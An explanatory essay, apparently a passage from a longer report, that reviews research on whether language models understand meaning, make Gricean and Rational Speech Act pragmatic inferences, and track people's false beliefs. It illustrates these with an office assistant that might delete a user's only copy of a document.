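Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject this division and argue that models can't interpret other people's communicative intentions either. In their example, Sita says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Only her intention settles whether the sentence is about an animal or a piece of sports equipment. That intention requires separate concepts for the two kinds of bat, though it needn't be a conscious thought. They argue that a language model encodes the letters of "bat" in the same vector (a list of numbers) for either meaning, and that its training teaches it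 only about tokens. They conclude that the model has nothing that could settle what its own words mean, or what Sita's mean.

The point about vectors holds only for the first step of processing. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) explain in *Understanding Large Language Models* that a model then updates each vector using the surrounding text. If "baseball" appears earlier, the vector for "bat" may lose its animal features. This removes one of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main reasons for thinking that the model can't tell the two meanings of "bat" apart, though it doesn't prove that the model has concepts in their sense.

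Their position would still have consequences for cooperation. They say chatbots are useful because readers give the text an "ersatz" meaning, pretending that a competent speaker produced it, and often learn something true as a result. On this view, a user could treat the assistant's warning like a gauge reading but not as testimony, because nobody would have asserted anything. The same reasoning suggests that its agreement to keep a backup wouldn't be a promise. Anyone who thinks cooperation requires partners who can make promises therefore has a reason to care whether models have intentions of their own.

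### The dispute in 2026

The two sides still disagree about whether current models understand. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews several sceptics, including Goddu and colleagues, who deny that current models have real beliefs or understanding. Van Rooij and Guest call AI systems "decoys", because psychologists may mistake good performance on a task for human-like cognition. In *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand* (2026), Masley argues that most leading theories of mind imply that current models think and understand, or at least make this likely enough to take seriously. Masley doesn't claim that models have conscious experiences. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) treats this question as less important than where meaning arises when people and models interact.

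Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks researchers lack good enough methods to settle this question. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) reports her view that AI is a kind of "alien intelligence" that works through non-human mechanisms. She proposes six principles for measuring AI intelligence better and wants to borrow methods from research on babies and animals, who can't tell psychologists what they are thinking. As a caution, she cites a horse in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from its questioners.

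*Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations* (Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki, *eLife*, 2026) gives some support to Mitchell's idea of non-human mechanisms. The researchers scanned the brains of 30 people while they read 108 sentences. Some pairs of sentences used nearly the same words with the roles swapped, such as "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director" and "The director brought the cameraman to the equipment." For every pair, the researchers measured how similar the two patterns of brain activity were and how similar a computer model's two representations were, then correlated the two sets of similarities.

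They were most interested in the 918 pairs with many words in common. The table shows the correlations with activity in the brain's language network for those pairs.

| How the computer represented a sentence | Correlation with brain activity |
|---|---|
| Average of its word vectors, ignoring order | −0.204 |
| Vectors from five transformers (the type of network behind current language models) | −0.045 |
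| Graph of the relations between its parts | 0.047 |
| Separate vectors for each role, such as the one who acts | 0.070 |

The transformers treated sentences with swapped roles as too similar, but they were older models that turn a sentence into a vector, including OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002. A separate analysis of a small version of Llama 3 also found mostly negative correlations. The researchers didn't compare people's scans with any model near the December 2026 frontier.

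Language models can identify who did what to whom. The method with separate vectors for each role relied on GPT-4 to identify the roles. When Fodor and colleagues asked GPT-4 directly how similar the sentences were, its answers correlated at 0.838 with human ratings on the difficult pairs, the highest of any method they tried. They stress that transformers do encode roles, but not in the way the brain does. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Who Did What to Whom?*, found something similar in four models. Their overall sentence representations didn't reflect the roles, but some attention heads, the components that pass information between words, captured them reliably.

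Resemblance to the brain is a doubtful test of understanding. In the *eLife* study, even people's similarity ratings barely correlated with brain activity on the difficult pairs. The researchers suspect this was partly because the raters compared sentences side by side, while the people in the scanner read them one at a time.

### How to test for understanding

An assistant can cooperate without a human-like brain, so tests should examine what it can do with the information it has taken in. Blaha, Abrams and colleagues (2022) argue in *Understanding Is a Process* that understanding comes in degrees and that no single test can establish it, because a system can pass a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure. They recommend using a series of probes to map where a system succeeds and fails. For the office assistant, three kinds of probe would be especially useful.

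**Robustness to rewording.** The assistant should notice the missing final version whether the user asks it to "clear out the old drafts" or to "tidy that folder before I see Priya". Keller and Eisenmann report that some older models passed well-known psychological tests but failed reworded versions, which suggests that the models had partly memorised the originals.

**Correct response to changed facts.** A tester can keep the request the same but put a copy of the final version in the other folder, where the user believes it is. The assistant should then give no warning. An assistant that warns about every deletion would pass the rewording test but fail this one.

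What the assistant has understood should affect what it does. It could explain the user's mistake very well when asked and still delete the only copy. Testers can check this by watching the files, and sometimes by intervening inside the model. In one experiment Andreas describes, researchers changed a model's internal representation of a full beaker to represent an empty one, and the model then never wrote instructions for pouring from it.

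## From what is said to what is meant

The request to clear out the old drafts leaves out details that a colleague would probably fill in without noticing. Pragmatic inference is the process of working out what a speaker means from their words, the context, and what else they could have said.

### Grice's maxims

Grice proposed that people in conversation follow a cooperative principle, which is to say what the purpose of the exchange calls for at that point. The principle includes more specific maxims. The table condenses the list of maxims in *Grice's System* and adds an example of what a hearer can conclude from each.

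| Maxim | What the speaker should do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Give as much information as the exchange needs, and no more | "Some of the drafts have comments" suggests that others don't. |
| Quality | Avoid saying things that you think are false or have no evidence for | "The final version is in the other folder" suggests that the speaker has reason to think so. |
| Relation | Be relevant | "Her coat's on her chair", in reply to "Is Priya in?", suggests that she is. |
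| Manner | Be clear, brief and orderly | "I saved the file and closed the laptop" suggests that the saving came first. |

An implicature is something a speaker means without saying it. The person who mentions the coat doesn't say where Priya is. But the remark would be pointless if it were unrelated to the question, and people are usually near their coats. The speaker can expect the hearer to work this out and has done nothing to prevent it, so the hearer concludes that the speaker means Priya is in.

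Indirect requests work in much the same way. "It's a bit warm in here", said to someone sitting by a closed window, can be a request to open it. In irony, the speaker breaks a maxim so openly that the hearer looks for another meaning. If the printer jams five minutes before a meeting and someone says "Perfect timing", they mean the opposite.

A speaker can cancel an implicature without contradiction. If someone asks whether Priya is in, "Her coat's on her chair, but she left it there last night" is a good answer, while "Priya is in, but she isn't" contradicts itself. A hearer should therefore be more willing to give up an implicature than something the speaker said.

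These inferences fail if the speaker isn't cooperative. Someone who wants to keep a visitor away from Priya might mention the coat to mislead them, and someone who is just listing what they can see may not be implying anything about Priya. The inferences also depend on what the speaker knows. Unless the speaker has looked at all the drafts, "Some of the drafts have comments" doesn't suggest that others have none.

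According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, neo-Gricean theorists have modified Grice's principles, and relevance theorists have replaced them with a principle of communicative efficiency.

### The inference as a calculation

Grice's account doesn't specify how confident a hearer should be in an implicature. In *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, Frank and Goodman (2012) proposed a way to calculate this, and researchers have since developed it into a family of models called Rational Speech Acts (RSA).

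In the standard example, a speaker wants a listener to pick out one of three objects: a blue square, a blue circle or a green square. The speaker can say only one word, chosen from "blue", "green", "square" and "circle", and says "blue". Two objects fit, but the square is the better guess, because a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle". The chapter *Introducing the Rational Speech Act framework* sets out the calculation in three steps. In the formulas, ∝ means "in proportion to", so each step ends with scaling the results to add up to 1.

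**Step 1: the literal listener.** This imaginary listener rules out the objects that the word doesn't fit and considers nothing else about the speaker's choice:

P_literal(object | word) ∝ fit(word, object) × P(object)

The fit is 1 if the word is true of the object and 0 if it isn't. P(object) is the prior, the probability that the speaker would refer to that object before saying anything. With equal priors of 1/3, the results are:

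| Word | Blue square | Blue circle | Green square |
|---|---|---|---|
| "blue" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| "green" | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "square" | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| "circle" | 0 | 1 | 0 |

**Step 2: the speaker.** The speaker prefers words that would lead the literal listener to the right object:

P_speaker(word | object) ∝ exp(α × [ln P_literal(object | word) − cost(word)])

The cost term is the effort of using a word, and α sets how strongly the speaker favours the most useful one. When the cost is zero and α = 1, the expression reduces to P_literal(object | word). For the blue circle, "blue" scores 0.5 and "circle" scores 1. Dividing both by their total of 1.5 gives 1/3 and 2/3.

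| Object the speaker means | "blue" | "green" | "square" | "circle" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Blue circle | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Green square | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

**Step 3: the pragmatic listener.** This listener works backwards from the word, using Bayes' rule:

P_pragmatic(object | word) ∝ P_speaker(word | object) × P(object)

For "blue", the blue square scores 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, the blue circle scores 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, and the green square scores 0. The total is 5/18, so the probabilities are (1/6) ÷ (5/18) = 0.6 for the blue square and (1/9) ÷ (5/18) = 0.4 for the blue circle.

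The move from 0.5 to 0.6 is small because a speaker with α = 1 only weakly prefers the more informative word. With α = 4, the listener gives the blue square a probability of about 0.89. But if the speaker picked at random between the two words that fit each object, "blue" would be equally likely for both blue objects, and the listener would give each a probability of 0.5. The inference therefore depends on the speaker trying to help.

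Priors can outweigh the choice of word. If the pragmatic listener thinks the speaker is twice as likely to talk about the blue circle as about the blue square, and steps 1 and 2 stay the same, the circle becomes the more likely referent, with a probability of 0.57.

Frank and Goodman tested the model by asking people to place bets. One group of 206 bet on the word a speaker would use for an object, and their bets correlated with the model's predictions at 0.98. Another 263 bet on the object a speaker meant by a word. To measure the priors, they told a third group only that the speaker had used an unknown word. With those priors, the model's predictions correlated with the second group's bets at 0.99. The correlation was still 0.87 without the easy predictions, where the word fitted only one object or didn't fit at all.

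The same steps explain why "some" usually suggests "not all", without a special rule for the word. Degen (2023), in *The Rational Speech Act Framework*, uses the sentence "Alex ate some of the cookies". There are four cookies, Alex is equally likely to have eaten any number from none to four, and the speaker can say "none", "some" or "all". A literal listener who hears "some" gives each number from one to four a probability of 0.25. A speaker who knows that Alex ate all four would say "all" with probability 0.8 and "some" with probability 0.2. For one, two or three cookies, "some" is the only true option, so the speaker always says it. A pragmatic listener who hears "some" therefore gives four cookies a probability of 0.2 ÷ 3.2, or about 0.06.

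### Where the model breaks down

The listener has to know which other words the speaker considered. "Clear out" could mean delete or archive. If the user might equally have typed "delete" or "archive", the model gives each meaning a probability of 0.5 unless the priors favor one. Suppose instead that this user never uses the word "archive". A user who wants the files archived then has only "clear out", while one who wants them deleted would say "delete" two times out of three. The pragmatic listener now gives archiving a probability of 0.75. Only the user's vocabulary has changed, so an assistant that is wrong about that vocabulary will draw the wrong conclusion with some confidence.

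Speakers also don't weigh their words as carefully as the model assumes. A user in a hurry may type the first phrase that comes to mind. The parameter α allows for some randomness, but one number can't describe every way people fall short of the ideal. Mayn, whose dissertation combines RSA with research on individual differences, studies how people vary in pragmatic ability and how listeners adjust to speakers who are better or worse at it.

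The amount of computation grows quickly too. The shapes example has four words and three objects, so its table has 12 cells. If a user could want each of 20 files kept, archived or deleted, there are 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, possible meanings. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10^30 strings of ten words, though few of them are sensible sentences. No listener can compare all of these, so a practical system has to consider a small sample of meanings and alternatives, and it can miss the right one. Degen lists both this problem of scale and people's limited reasoning among the main challenges for RSA.

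Engineers have nevertheless used RSA in systems for navigation and human–robot collaboration (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026, *When Contextual Inference Fails*). These systems handle literal meaning and pragmatic inference in separate components, so an engineer can adjust the inference without changing the literal meaning. Current assistants mostly lack this separation. A language model learns from text that people wrote with pragmatic inferences in mind, and researchers have to test which of those inferences it has learned to make.

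### Implicature, irony and indirect requests in language models

Early results are now mostly of historical interest. In 2023, the largest gaps between models and people were in humour, irony and broken conversational maxims. *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) compared how people and five models, including GPT-4 and GPT-4o, interpreted implied meanings, and found that the larger models' interpretations were generally closer to people's.

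*PILAPS* (Cao, Korhonen and Liu, 2026) tested eight newer models on 1,886 multiple-choice questions in English and Mandarin. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash did best. On short English stories written for such tests, it picked the intended meaning for 97% of indirect remarks, 97% of ironic ones and 98% of those that broke a conversational maxim.

Cao and colleagues also made longer questions from dialogue in *The Big Bang Theory*, an American sitcom. Ten native English speakers answered the same questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

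| | Humour | Irony | Broken maxims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78 | 95 | 87 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62 | 85 | 65 |
| Qwen3-32B | 50 | 50 | 52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27 | 48 | 47 |
| People | 66 | 85 | 79 |

Gemini did better than the people on all three, and on a comparable Mandarin set it fell behind only on broken maxims, scoring 90% to their 91%. The study tested ten people per language, all from the University of Cambridge, so differences of a few points mean little. The scripts may also have been in Gemini's training data. Cao and colleagues changed the characters' names to make the scenes harder to recognise, but the right answer to each humour question was still the original punchline. But they also switched off or minimised the models' built-in reasoning, which may have lowered some models' scores.

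The models' most common mistake was to take a remark literally, which accounted for 79% of their errors on the short English stories. They differed most from people on irony in Mandarin dialogue, where 76% of the models' errors were literal, compared with 15% of people's. Prompting the models to think about the speaker's state of mind reduced the share of literal errors, but often they just chose a different wrong answer.

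Stronger models can make the opposite mistake and read too much into a remark. *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) keeps a question the same and changes the situation. When a timid guest asks a host sitting by an open window, "Don't you feel cold?", the guest is asking the host to close it. In other situations, the same words could be an offer or a criticism. The model has to choose among five meanings, and each wrong one would be reasonable in a different situation.

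On 400 hard questions, OpenAI's o3 scored 67%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 65% and GPT-5 scored 62%, while people averaged 88%. These questions exaggerate the usual gap. Arai and Ren chose them partly because models and human annotators had disagreed about them, and GPT-4o scored 62% on them but 82% on the full set of 819. The human score is also high partly by design, since at least four of five annotators had agreed on the answer to every question.

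The errors are more informative than the totals. In two questions, the model gave one detail more weight than the rest of the scene. In the first, an older sibling "confidently" asks a younger one struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, but the model chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." In the second, a parent who had ignored a child's request for louder music asks, with a sheepish expression, for it to be turned down. People thought the parent wanted the music quieter, while the model chose an apology for not considering the child's love of music.

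A good listener also has to drop an implicature when the speaker cancels it. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 271 items. In a typical one, Bo offers to help and Aya replies, "I think Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks." This suggests that Bo could buy them. Aya then cancels the suggestion by adding that Cai must have got round to it by now.

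The table gives the share of conversational items that people and the best model each got right. Researchers wrote some of these conversations for earlier tests, and others came from recordings of real phone calls.

| | Written for tests | Real phone calls |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the implicature: people | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Recognised the implicature: best model | 0.81 (GPT-5.4 Thinking) | 0.60 (Llama 3.3 70B) |
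| Recognised it and then weakened it: people | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Recognised it and then weakened it: best model | 0.76 (Qwen 3 32B Thinking) | 0.40 (Qwen 3 32B Thinking) |

The scores for people and models aren't strictly comparable. People rated how likely each implied statement was on a seven-point scale. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues adjusted the ratings for how each person used the scale, then counted an average above zero as recognition. The models had to call each statement true or false. This difference matters for weak implicatures, such as when a caller says that they live close to the golf course and the implied statement is that they play golf near home. A model that answers "false" may simply be applying a stricter standard than the one used for people.

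Correct answers can also mislead. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B correctly answered every item about "some" and "all" even when the researchers removed the speaker's sentence. With no remark to interpret, the models must have been relying on what is usually true. GPT-5.4's results on the phone calls would also fit a tendency to stick with a first impression. The model kept its answer after an irrelevant remark in 96% of cases, but changed it correctly after a cancellation in only 32%. However, the researchers estimated its probabilities from ten answers per question, so they could have missed small changes.

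### Vague instructions

An instruction can leave something out because the context supplies it, or because the speaker forgot. Bila and colleagues tested whether models can learn which kind of speaker they are dealing with. The models built structures from coloured blocks by giving coordinates. An instruction might ask for a stack of three green blocks and then for "a yellow stack" beside it, without specifying the yellow stack's height. A listener would naturally infer that it should also have three blocks.

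One speaker, Pragmatic Pia, left out the number or colour only when this inference gave the right answer. The other, Literal Lisa, gave 12 incomplete instructions in each session, and the inference was wrong for eight of them. After each attempt, the models saw the structure the speaker wanted.

With Pia, GPT-5.1 made the expected inference 98% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 92% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 89%, without any examples to learn from. With Lisa, Claude stayed at 92%, while GPT-5.1 fell to 79% and Gemini to 70%. The models could not work out the right number or colour and were partly guessing, so the better response was to be less confident, not necessarily to make the inference less often. On a four-point scale, confidence in answers to incomplete instructions was lower with Lisa than with Pia by 0.6 points for GPT-5.1, 0.28 for Gemini and 0.1 for Claude. Human builders in an earlier experiment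 with the same instructions showed a larger difference.

Even the models that detected the difference made little use of it. When they could ask questions for a small penalty, they asked Lisa hardly more often than Pia. Afterwards they correctly described Pia's instructions as easier to follow, but wrongly explained that Lisa left things out more often, when both speakers had given the same number of incomplete instructions.

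A wrong guess can do more harm when the system can change real files or servers. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) reports tests of five coding-agent configurations, including versions of Claude Code and Codex, on 69 families of tasks in running and maintaining software. The researchers varied how clearly the instruction stated the intention and the target, and how much damage a mistake could do, while keeping the correct safe action the same. Agents acted on the wrong thing mainly because the target was ambiguous. Signs that a mistake would do widespread damage had only a weak effect on what they did. An office assistant with the same weakness would choose between two folders called "Drafts" almost as readily when one held the only copy of a contract as when neither held anything important.

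These results depend on both the language model and its harness, the software that assembles the model's context and manages its use of tools. *AM-Bench* (2026) tests agents under seven conditions with different information gaps, using several combinations of model and harness. The same change of harness could raise one model's success rate and lower another's, so an agent's score on vague instructions does not measure the model's pragmatic ability alone.

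### Faulty inference or missing context

A model that misunderstands someone may have drawn the wrong conclusion from the context or lacked the information it needed. The mistakes about the groceries and the music are clearly faulty inferences, because the model had the same description as the people who agreed on the answer. The same is probably true of most literal readings of irony, since people usually understood the remarks from the same text.

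Lisa's incomplete instructions are different because the colour she had in mind couldn't be inferred from her words, so the wrong structures came from missing information. But a model that had seen her earlier omissions and was still confident in its guess also made a faulty inference about how far to trust her. The phone calls probably involve both problems, since even people recognised only 78% of the implicatures.

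None of these studies measured the two causes on the same tasks with the strongest models of December 2026. A tester could do so by supplying the missing fact and checking whether the error disappears. Gemini's scores on short stories suggest that good models interpret most remarks correctly when the text includes everything they need. In ordinary work they often lack some of that information, so missing context is probably the larger problem there.

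Better inference could help the assistant decide whether "clear out" in the request about the drafts means delete. But to discover the user's mistake, it has to look in both folders and keep track of what the user believes is in them.

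## Tests of whether models track what people believe

The office assistant can see that the final version of the document is missing. To know that it should warn the user, it also has to infer that the user thinks the document is safe, which isn't recorded in any folder. In 1983 the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the false-belief task to test whether children can make this kind of inference. AI researchers now give versions of it to language models.

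### The false-belief task

The best-known version has the same plot as the story of Jill's toy. Anne moves Sally's marble from a basket to a box while Sally is out of the room. The child being tested should say that Sally will look for it in the basket.

A test of whether someone tracks a character's beliefs shows very little unless the character's belief is false. If Sally had watched Anne move the marble to the box, she would know it was there, and a child who ignored her completely would pass by saying where the marble was.

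*Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) makes the same point with a computer program that predicts what a friend will guess is in a candy box. The box contains a pencil, but the friend sees only the label. The program needs one variable for the actual contents ("pencil") and another for what the friend believes they are ("candy"). With both, it correctly predicts that the friend will guess candy. In a simpler programming language that can't represent the friend's belief separately, the closest available program gives the friend access to the actual contents, so it predicts "pencil".

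A correct answer doesn't prove that a model keeps two such variables, because the rule "name the place where the object started" also gives "the basket". Good test sets therefore include controls. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) uses 192 short passages that Trott and colleagues built from 12 templates in 2023. The character sees the object move in some passages but not in others. Every passage mentions both locations twice, and the order of the mentions varies, so a model can't succeed by always picking the first or last place named.

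### Early scores and how they fell

Michal Kosinski's early results caused much of the excitement about language models and theory of mind. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) gives the best-known figure, 93% on false-belief tasks for a version of GPT-3.5, about the level of a nine-year-old. For the study as published in 2024, a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote 40 new tasks, so that models couldn't have memorised them. Kosinski also scored them more strictly, counting a task as solved only if the model answered eight variants correctly, including some in which the character's belief was true. The same version of GPT-3.5 solved 20% of the tasks, while GPT-4 solved 75%, about as many as six-year-old children.

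Tomer Ullman showed in 2023 that small changes to a test story could make a model fail. In one standard story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and wrongly believes it contains chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 still answered that the person believed it contained chocolate.

Strachan and colleagues (2024) gave people and models a wider set of tests. Keller and Eisenmann report that GPT-4 matched people on false beliefs and did better on irony. It did poorly on the faux pas test, which uses stories where someone says something hurtful because they don't know a relevant fact. Cuzzolin (2026) notes in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* that the faux pas test was the only one on which Llama 2 beat people.

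Both faux pas results were misleading. In follow-up tests, Strachan and colleagues found that Llama 2 probably did well because it tended to answer that characters didn't know things, whatever the story suggested. GPT-4 seemed to make the right inference but avoided committing to it.

Many of these tests were also older than the models, so the answers may have been in the training data. Chen and colleagues wrote a new set of questions in 2024 to avoid this, and GPT-4 scored about ten percentage points below people in every category.

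Sclar and colleagues (2025) reported the lowest scores, using a program that searched for story structures that would be difficult for models. Accuracy fell as low as 9% for GPT-4o and 0% for Llama-3.1-70B. Because the program was searching for failures, these scores are a poor guide to how often the models would misjudge someone in an ordinary conversation. But it would have found far fewer failures in a model that reliably tracked who saw what.

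### Altered stories in 2026

Newer models often write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (January 2026), de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn tested four of these reasoning models, plus Claude with its reasoning switched off, on Sally–Anne stories and 14 new items based on Ullman's alterations. The table shows average scores, where 1 means every answer and its explanation were correct. In a second-order story, the model must say what one character thinks another believes.

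| Model | Sally–Anne | Second-order Sally–Anne | Altered stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, with reasoning | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Grok-3-mini | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Claude, without reasoning | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The reasoning models lost most of their marks on two kinds of alteration, each tested with only two items. In one story, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves for school. Lin moves it onto a suitcase in the same room. When Adu returns, the flower is in plain view, so he should go to the suitcase. All five models scored zero on both items of this kind. Claude classified the story as a "classic false belief task" in its reasoning and predicted that Adu would look on the chest.

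De Haan and colleagues think the models fail because they can't picture the scene. Work by Pi and colleagues, which Keller and Eisenmann describe, gives this some support. When Pi and colleagues spelled out the consequences of an alteration, such as that a person can see into a transparent bag, many of the errors disappeared. The models had missed a fact about the bag, but could reason about the belief once that fact was supplied. But Claude's remark about a "classic" task suggests that it also recognised a familiar kind of story and gave the usual answer. Both explanations may be true, since a model that recognises a familiar story may be less likely to work out what Adu can see.

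Adults also fail some altered versions of the stories, though they plainly have a real grasp of beliefs. This weakens the argument from brittleness, because one failure after a trivial change can't show that a model lacks that grasp. A fair test gives the same altered stories to people and models to see whether models fail more often or on different stories.

It also helps to check whether the model can correct a wrong answer. In one of the altered stories, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and then writes "nike shoes" on the label. Claude without reasoning said that Jake would believe the box contained shoes. When asked why, it corrected its answer, explaining that Jake had just put the toys in. The mistake looks more like a lapse than an inability. A similar lapse would still be a serious problem in an assistant that deletes files, since the user may not question the decision until the files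 are gone.

### The newest comparisons with people

In most of these tests, the model reads about characters and answers questions about them. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues instead had people and models play against opponents that tried to predict them (*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, August 2026).

In the inspection game, the player is an employee who chooses each round whether to work or shirk, while an employer chooses whether to inspect. To do well, the employee has to anticipate the employer's choice. The employer was a program that tracked the player's habits and accounted for how its own past choices would affect what the player expected. Sixty-seven people played 150 rounds each. The researchers also tested the effect of asking a model to predict the employer's choice before making its own.

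| Player | Rounds spent working | Rounds with a change of choice | Average payoff (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34% | 46% | 0.545 |
| GPT-5 | 34% | 53% | 0.533 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5% | 4% | 0.371 |
| GPT-4.1, predicting first | 47% | 70% | 0.556 |
| DeepSeek | 1% | 0.4% | 0.359 |
| DeepSeek, predicting first | 40% | 39% | 0.502 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, predicting first | 23% | 22% | 0.448 |

Without any special instruction, GPT-5 did about as well as people. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek shirked almost every round until Sohail and colleagues asked them to make predictions. All three models given this instruction earned more, and the researchers conclude that it made the models' reasoning about their opponent more sophisticated.

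That is probably only part of the explanation. GPT-4.1 predicted the employer better than chance, but DeepSeek did no better than chance, and Gemini did worse. Some of the improvement may have come from the models varying their choices, which makes a player harder to exploit.

The second game was rock-paper-scissors against programs at three levels of sophistication. GPT-5 beat the human average at every level, and its results improved as the opponents became more sophisticated, while people's got slightly worse. But the models saw a written record of the last ten rounds and had no time limit, while people had to remember past rounds and choose within three seconds.

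The researchers ran the models between August and October 2025, so even GPT-5's results come from an older generation of models. The games also measure a different skill from the false-belief task. Predicting a rival's next move requires some understanding of how the rival thinks, but a player can be good at it and still not notice that a colleague has missed some news.

FANToM, a test that Kim and colleagues published in 2023, uses stories told as group conversations in which people join late, or leave and come back, and so miss some of what the others said. The model has to say what a participant believes, who could answer a question, and who has a certain piece of information. Under the strictest scoring, the model must answer every such question about a scenario correctly.

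A LessWrong post, *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief*, reports a rerun of a fifth of the test on models from 2026. GPT-5.5 had a strict score of 67.4, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro also scored above 60. The highest score in 2023 was 12.3, by GPT-4. The graduate students who took the original test scored 87.5.

The models did much better when asked to choose between two possible beliefs than when asked to list everyone who knew a particular fact. People did about equally well on both. This suggests that people keep one picture of who knows what and use it for every question, while the models' picture depends more on the form of the question.

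The models sometimes overestimated and sometimes underestimated what people knew. In one conversation, Josue talks about volunteering in Ecuador before Nathaniel joins. Opus 4.8 answered as if Nathaniel knew about it, because Josue had told the group. In another, Cash heard the others discuss something, but GPT-5.5 left him off a list of people who knew it because he hadn't explicitly shown that he did. GPT-4's answers on the faux pas stories were similarly cautious about what characters knew.

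The gap between models and people is less certain than the scores suggest. The rerun graded answers with a language model, while the original test used simpler automatic methods. Some questions are also flawed. In one conversation, Collin seems to mistake Nina, who has just joined, for Elena, who was there earlier. A model could reasonably answer that Collin thinks Nina heard what Elena heard, but this is wrong according to the answer key.

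*From Belief Inference to Task Action* (October 2026) helps to locate the difficulty by testing separately whether models can identify where things are, who had access to that information, and what each person believes. A small Qwen model with 4 billion parameters got 93.1% of the entries about the household right, but only 33.8% of those about who had access to that information.

Correctly telling the models who had seen what raised the small model's accuracy on beliefs from 49.3% to 60.2%, and a larger 27-billion-parameter Qwen model's from 62.8% to 91.4%. The larger model's main problem was therefore working this out for itself, but the small model often drew the wrong conclusion even with the information.

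The problem is more common in some models than in others. In 192 cases, the larger Qwen model located everything correctly but made a mistake about access, while a Gemini model did so in only one.

*OmniToM* (2026) asks models to list the beliefs of every character in a story. Its score penalises both missing beliefs and invented ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 61.63 out of 100. When the models only had to classify beliefs, the best accuracy was about 86%. Models may therefore overlook beliefs that they could reason about well enough if someone pointed them out. This is a problem for an assistant whose user hasn't mentioned what they believe.

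### A user's own mistaken belief

Mirac Suzgun, James Zou and colleagues studied what happens when the mistaken person is the user rather than a character in a story. Their test, KaBLE, has 13,000 questions about belief, knowledge and fact. In one task, the user says "I believe that", followed by a true or false statement, and then asks, "Do I believe that?" The model can answer yes, no or undeterminable. The correct answer is always yes, because the user has just said so.

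The 2024 preprint *Belief in the Machine*, by Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, tested 15 models. They correctly confirmed that the user held a false belief 54.4% of the time, and that someone else did 80.7% of the time. The final paper, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), covers 24 models and counts GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and later models as "newer". The table shows how often the models correctly confirmed that someone held a false belief. Dolan (2025) also reports the figures for newer models in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth*.

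| Who holds the false belief | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else ("Mary believes that…") | 79% | 95% |
| The user ("I believe that…") | 52.5% | 62.6% |

Newer models were better than older ones at recognizing false beliefs, whether the user or a third person held them. But they still did worse with the user's beliefs, and the gap grew from 26.5 to 32.4 percentage points. GPT-4o confirmed 98.2% of users' true beliefs and 64.4% of their false ones. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from over 90% on true beliefs to 14.4% on false ones, so the ability to reason before answering doesn't solve the problem by itself.

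The models often corrected the user instead of confirming the belief, according to Nature Asia's press release on the paper (2025). Correcting a belief is different from registering it. Suppose the user tells the office assistant, "I believe the final version is in the other folder." The assistant can correct this just by checking the folder, but to register the belief it has to remember that the user holds it and work out what follows. The user may have told Priya that the document is ready. They also asked the assistant to get rid of the drafts because they thought a finished copy existed, so it should check with them before doing so.

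An assistant that had only made the comparison could correctly write "The other folder doesn't contain a final version" and then delete the drafts anyway, and the document would be lost. An assistant can also register a false belief without agreeing with it. The press release gives the example of mental health doctors, who often need to acknowledge a patient's false belief to diagnose and treat them.

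Still, the test doesn't show that models can't represent a user's false belief. If newer models can handle Mary's false beliefs 95% of the time, they can probably represent false beliefs in general. Developers train assistants not to endorse falsehoods, and answering "yes" may seem too close to endorsing one. The question is also odd because people rarely ask whether they believe something they have just said they believe. A cooperative listener might therefore take "Do I believe that?" to mean "Am I right?" That would be a reasonable pragmatic inference, but the resulting answer counts as wrong on this test.

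*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase* (2026) repeats the first-person task on ten models with 18 ways of expressing a belief, including "I am certain", "I was told" and "I seriously doubt". Performance seems to depend on the phrasing, so a score for "I believe that" alone is a poor guide to how a model treats users' mistakes in general.

The 2025 paper shows that the models of its time hadn't closed the gap, but it can't show whether the strongest models of December 2026 have, because it came out more than a year before them. A more useful test for these newer models would skip the odd question and ask what the user will do next. An assistant that has registered the user's belief should predict that the user will look for the document in the other folder.

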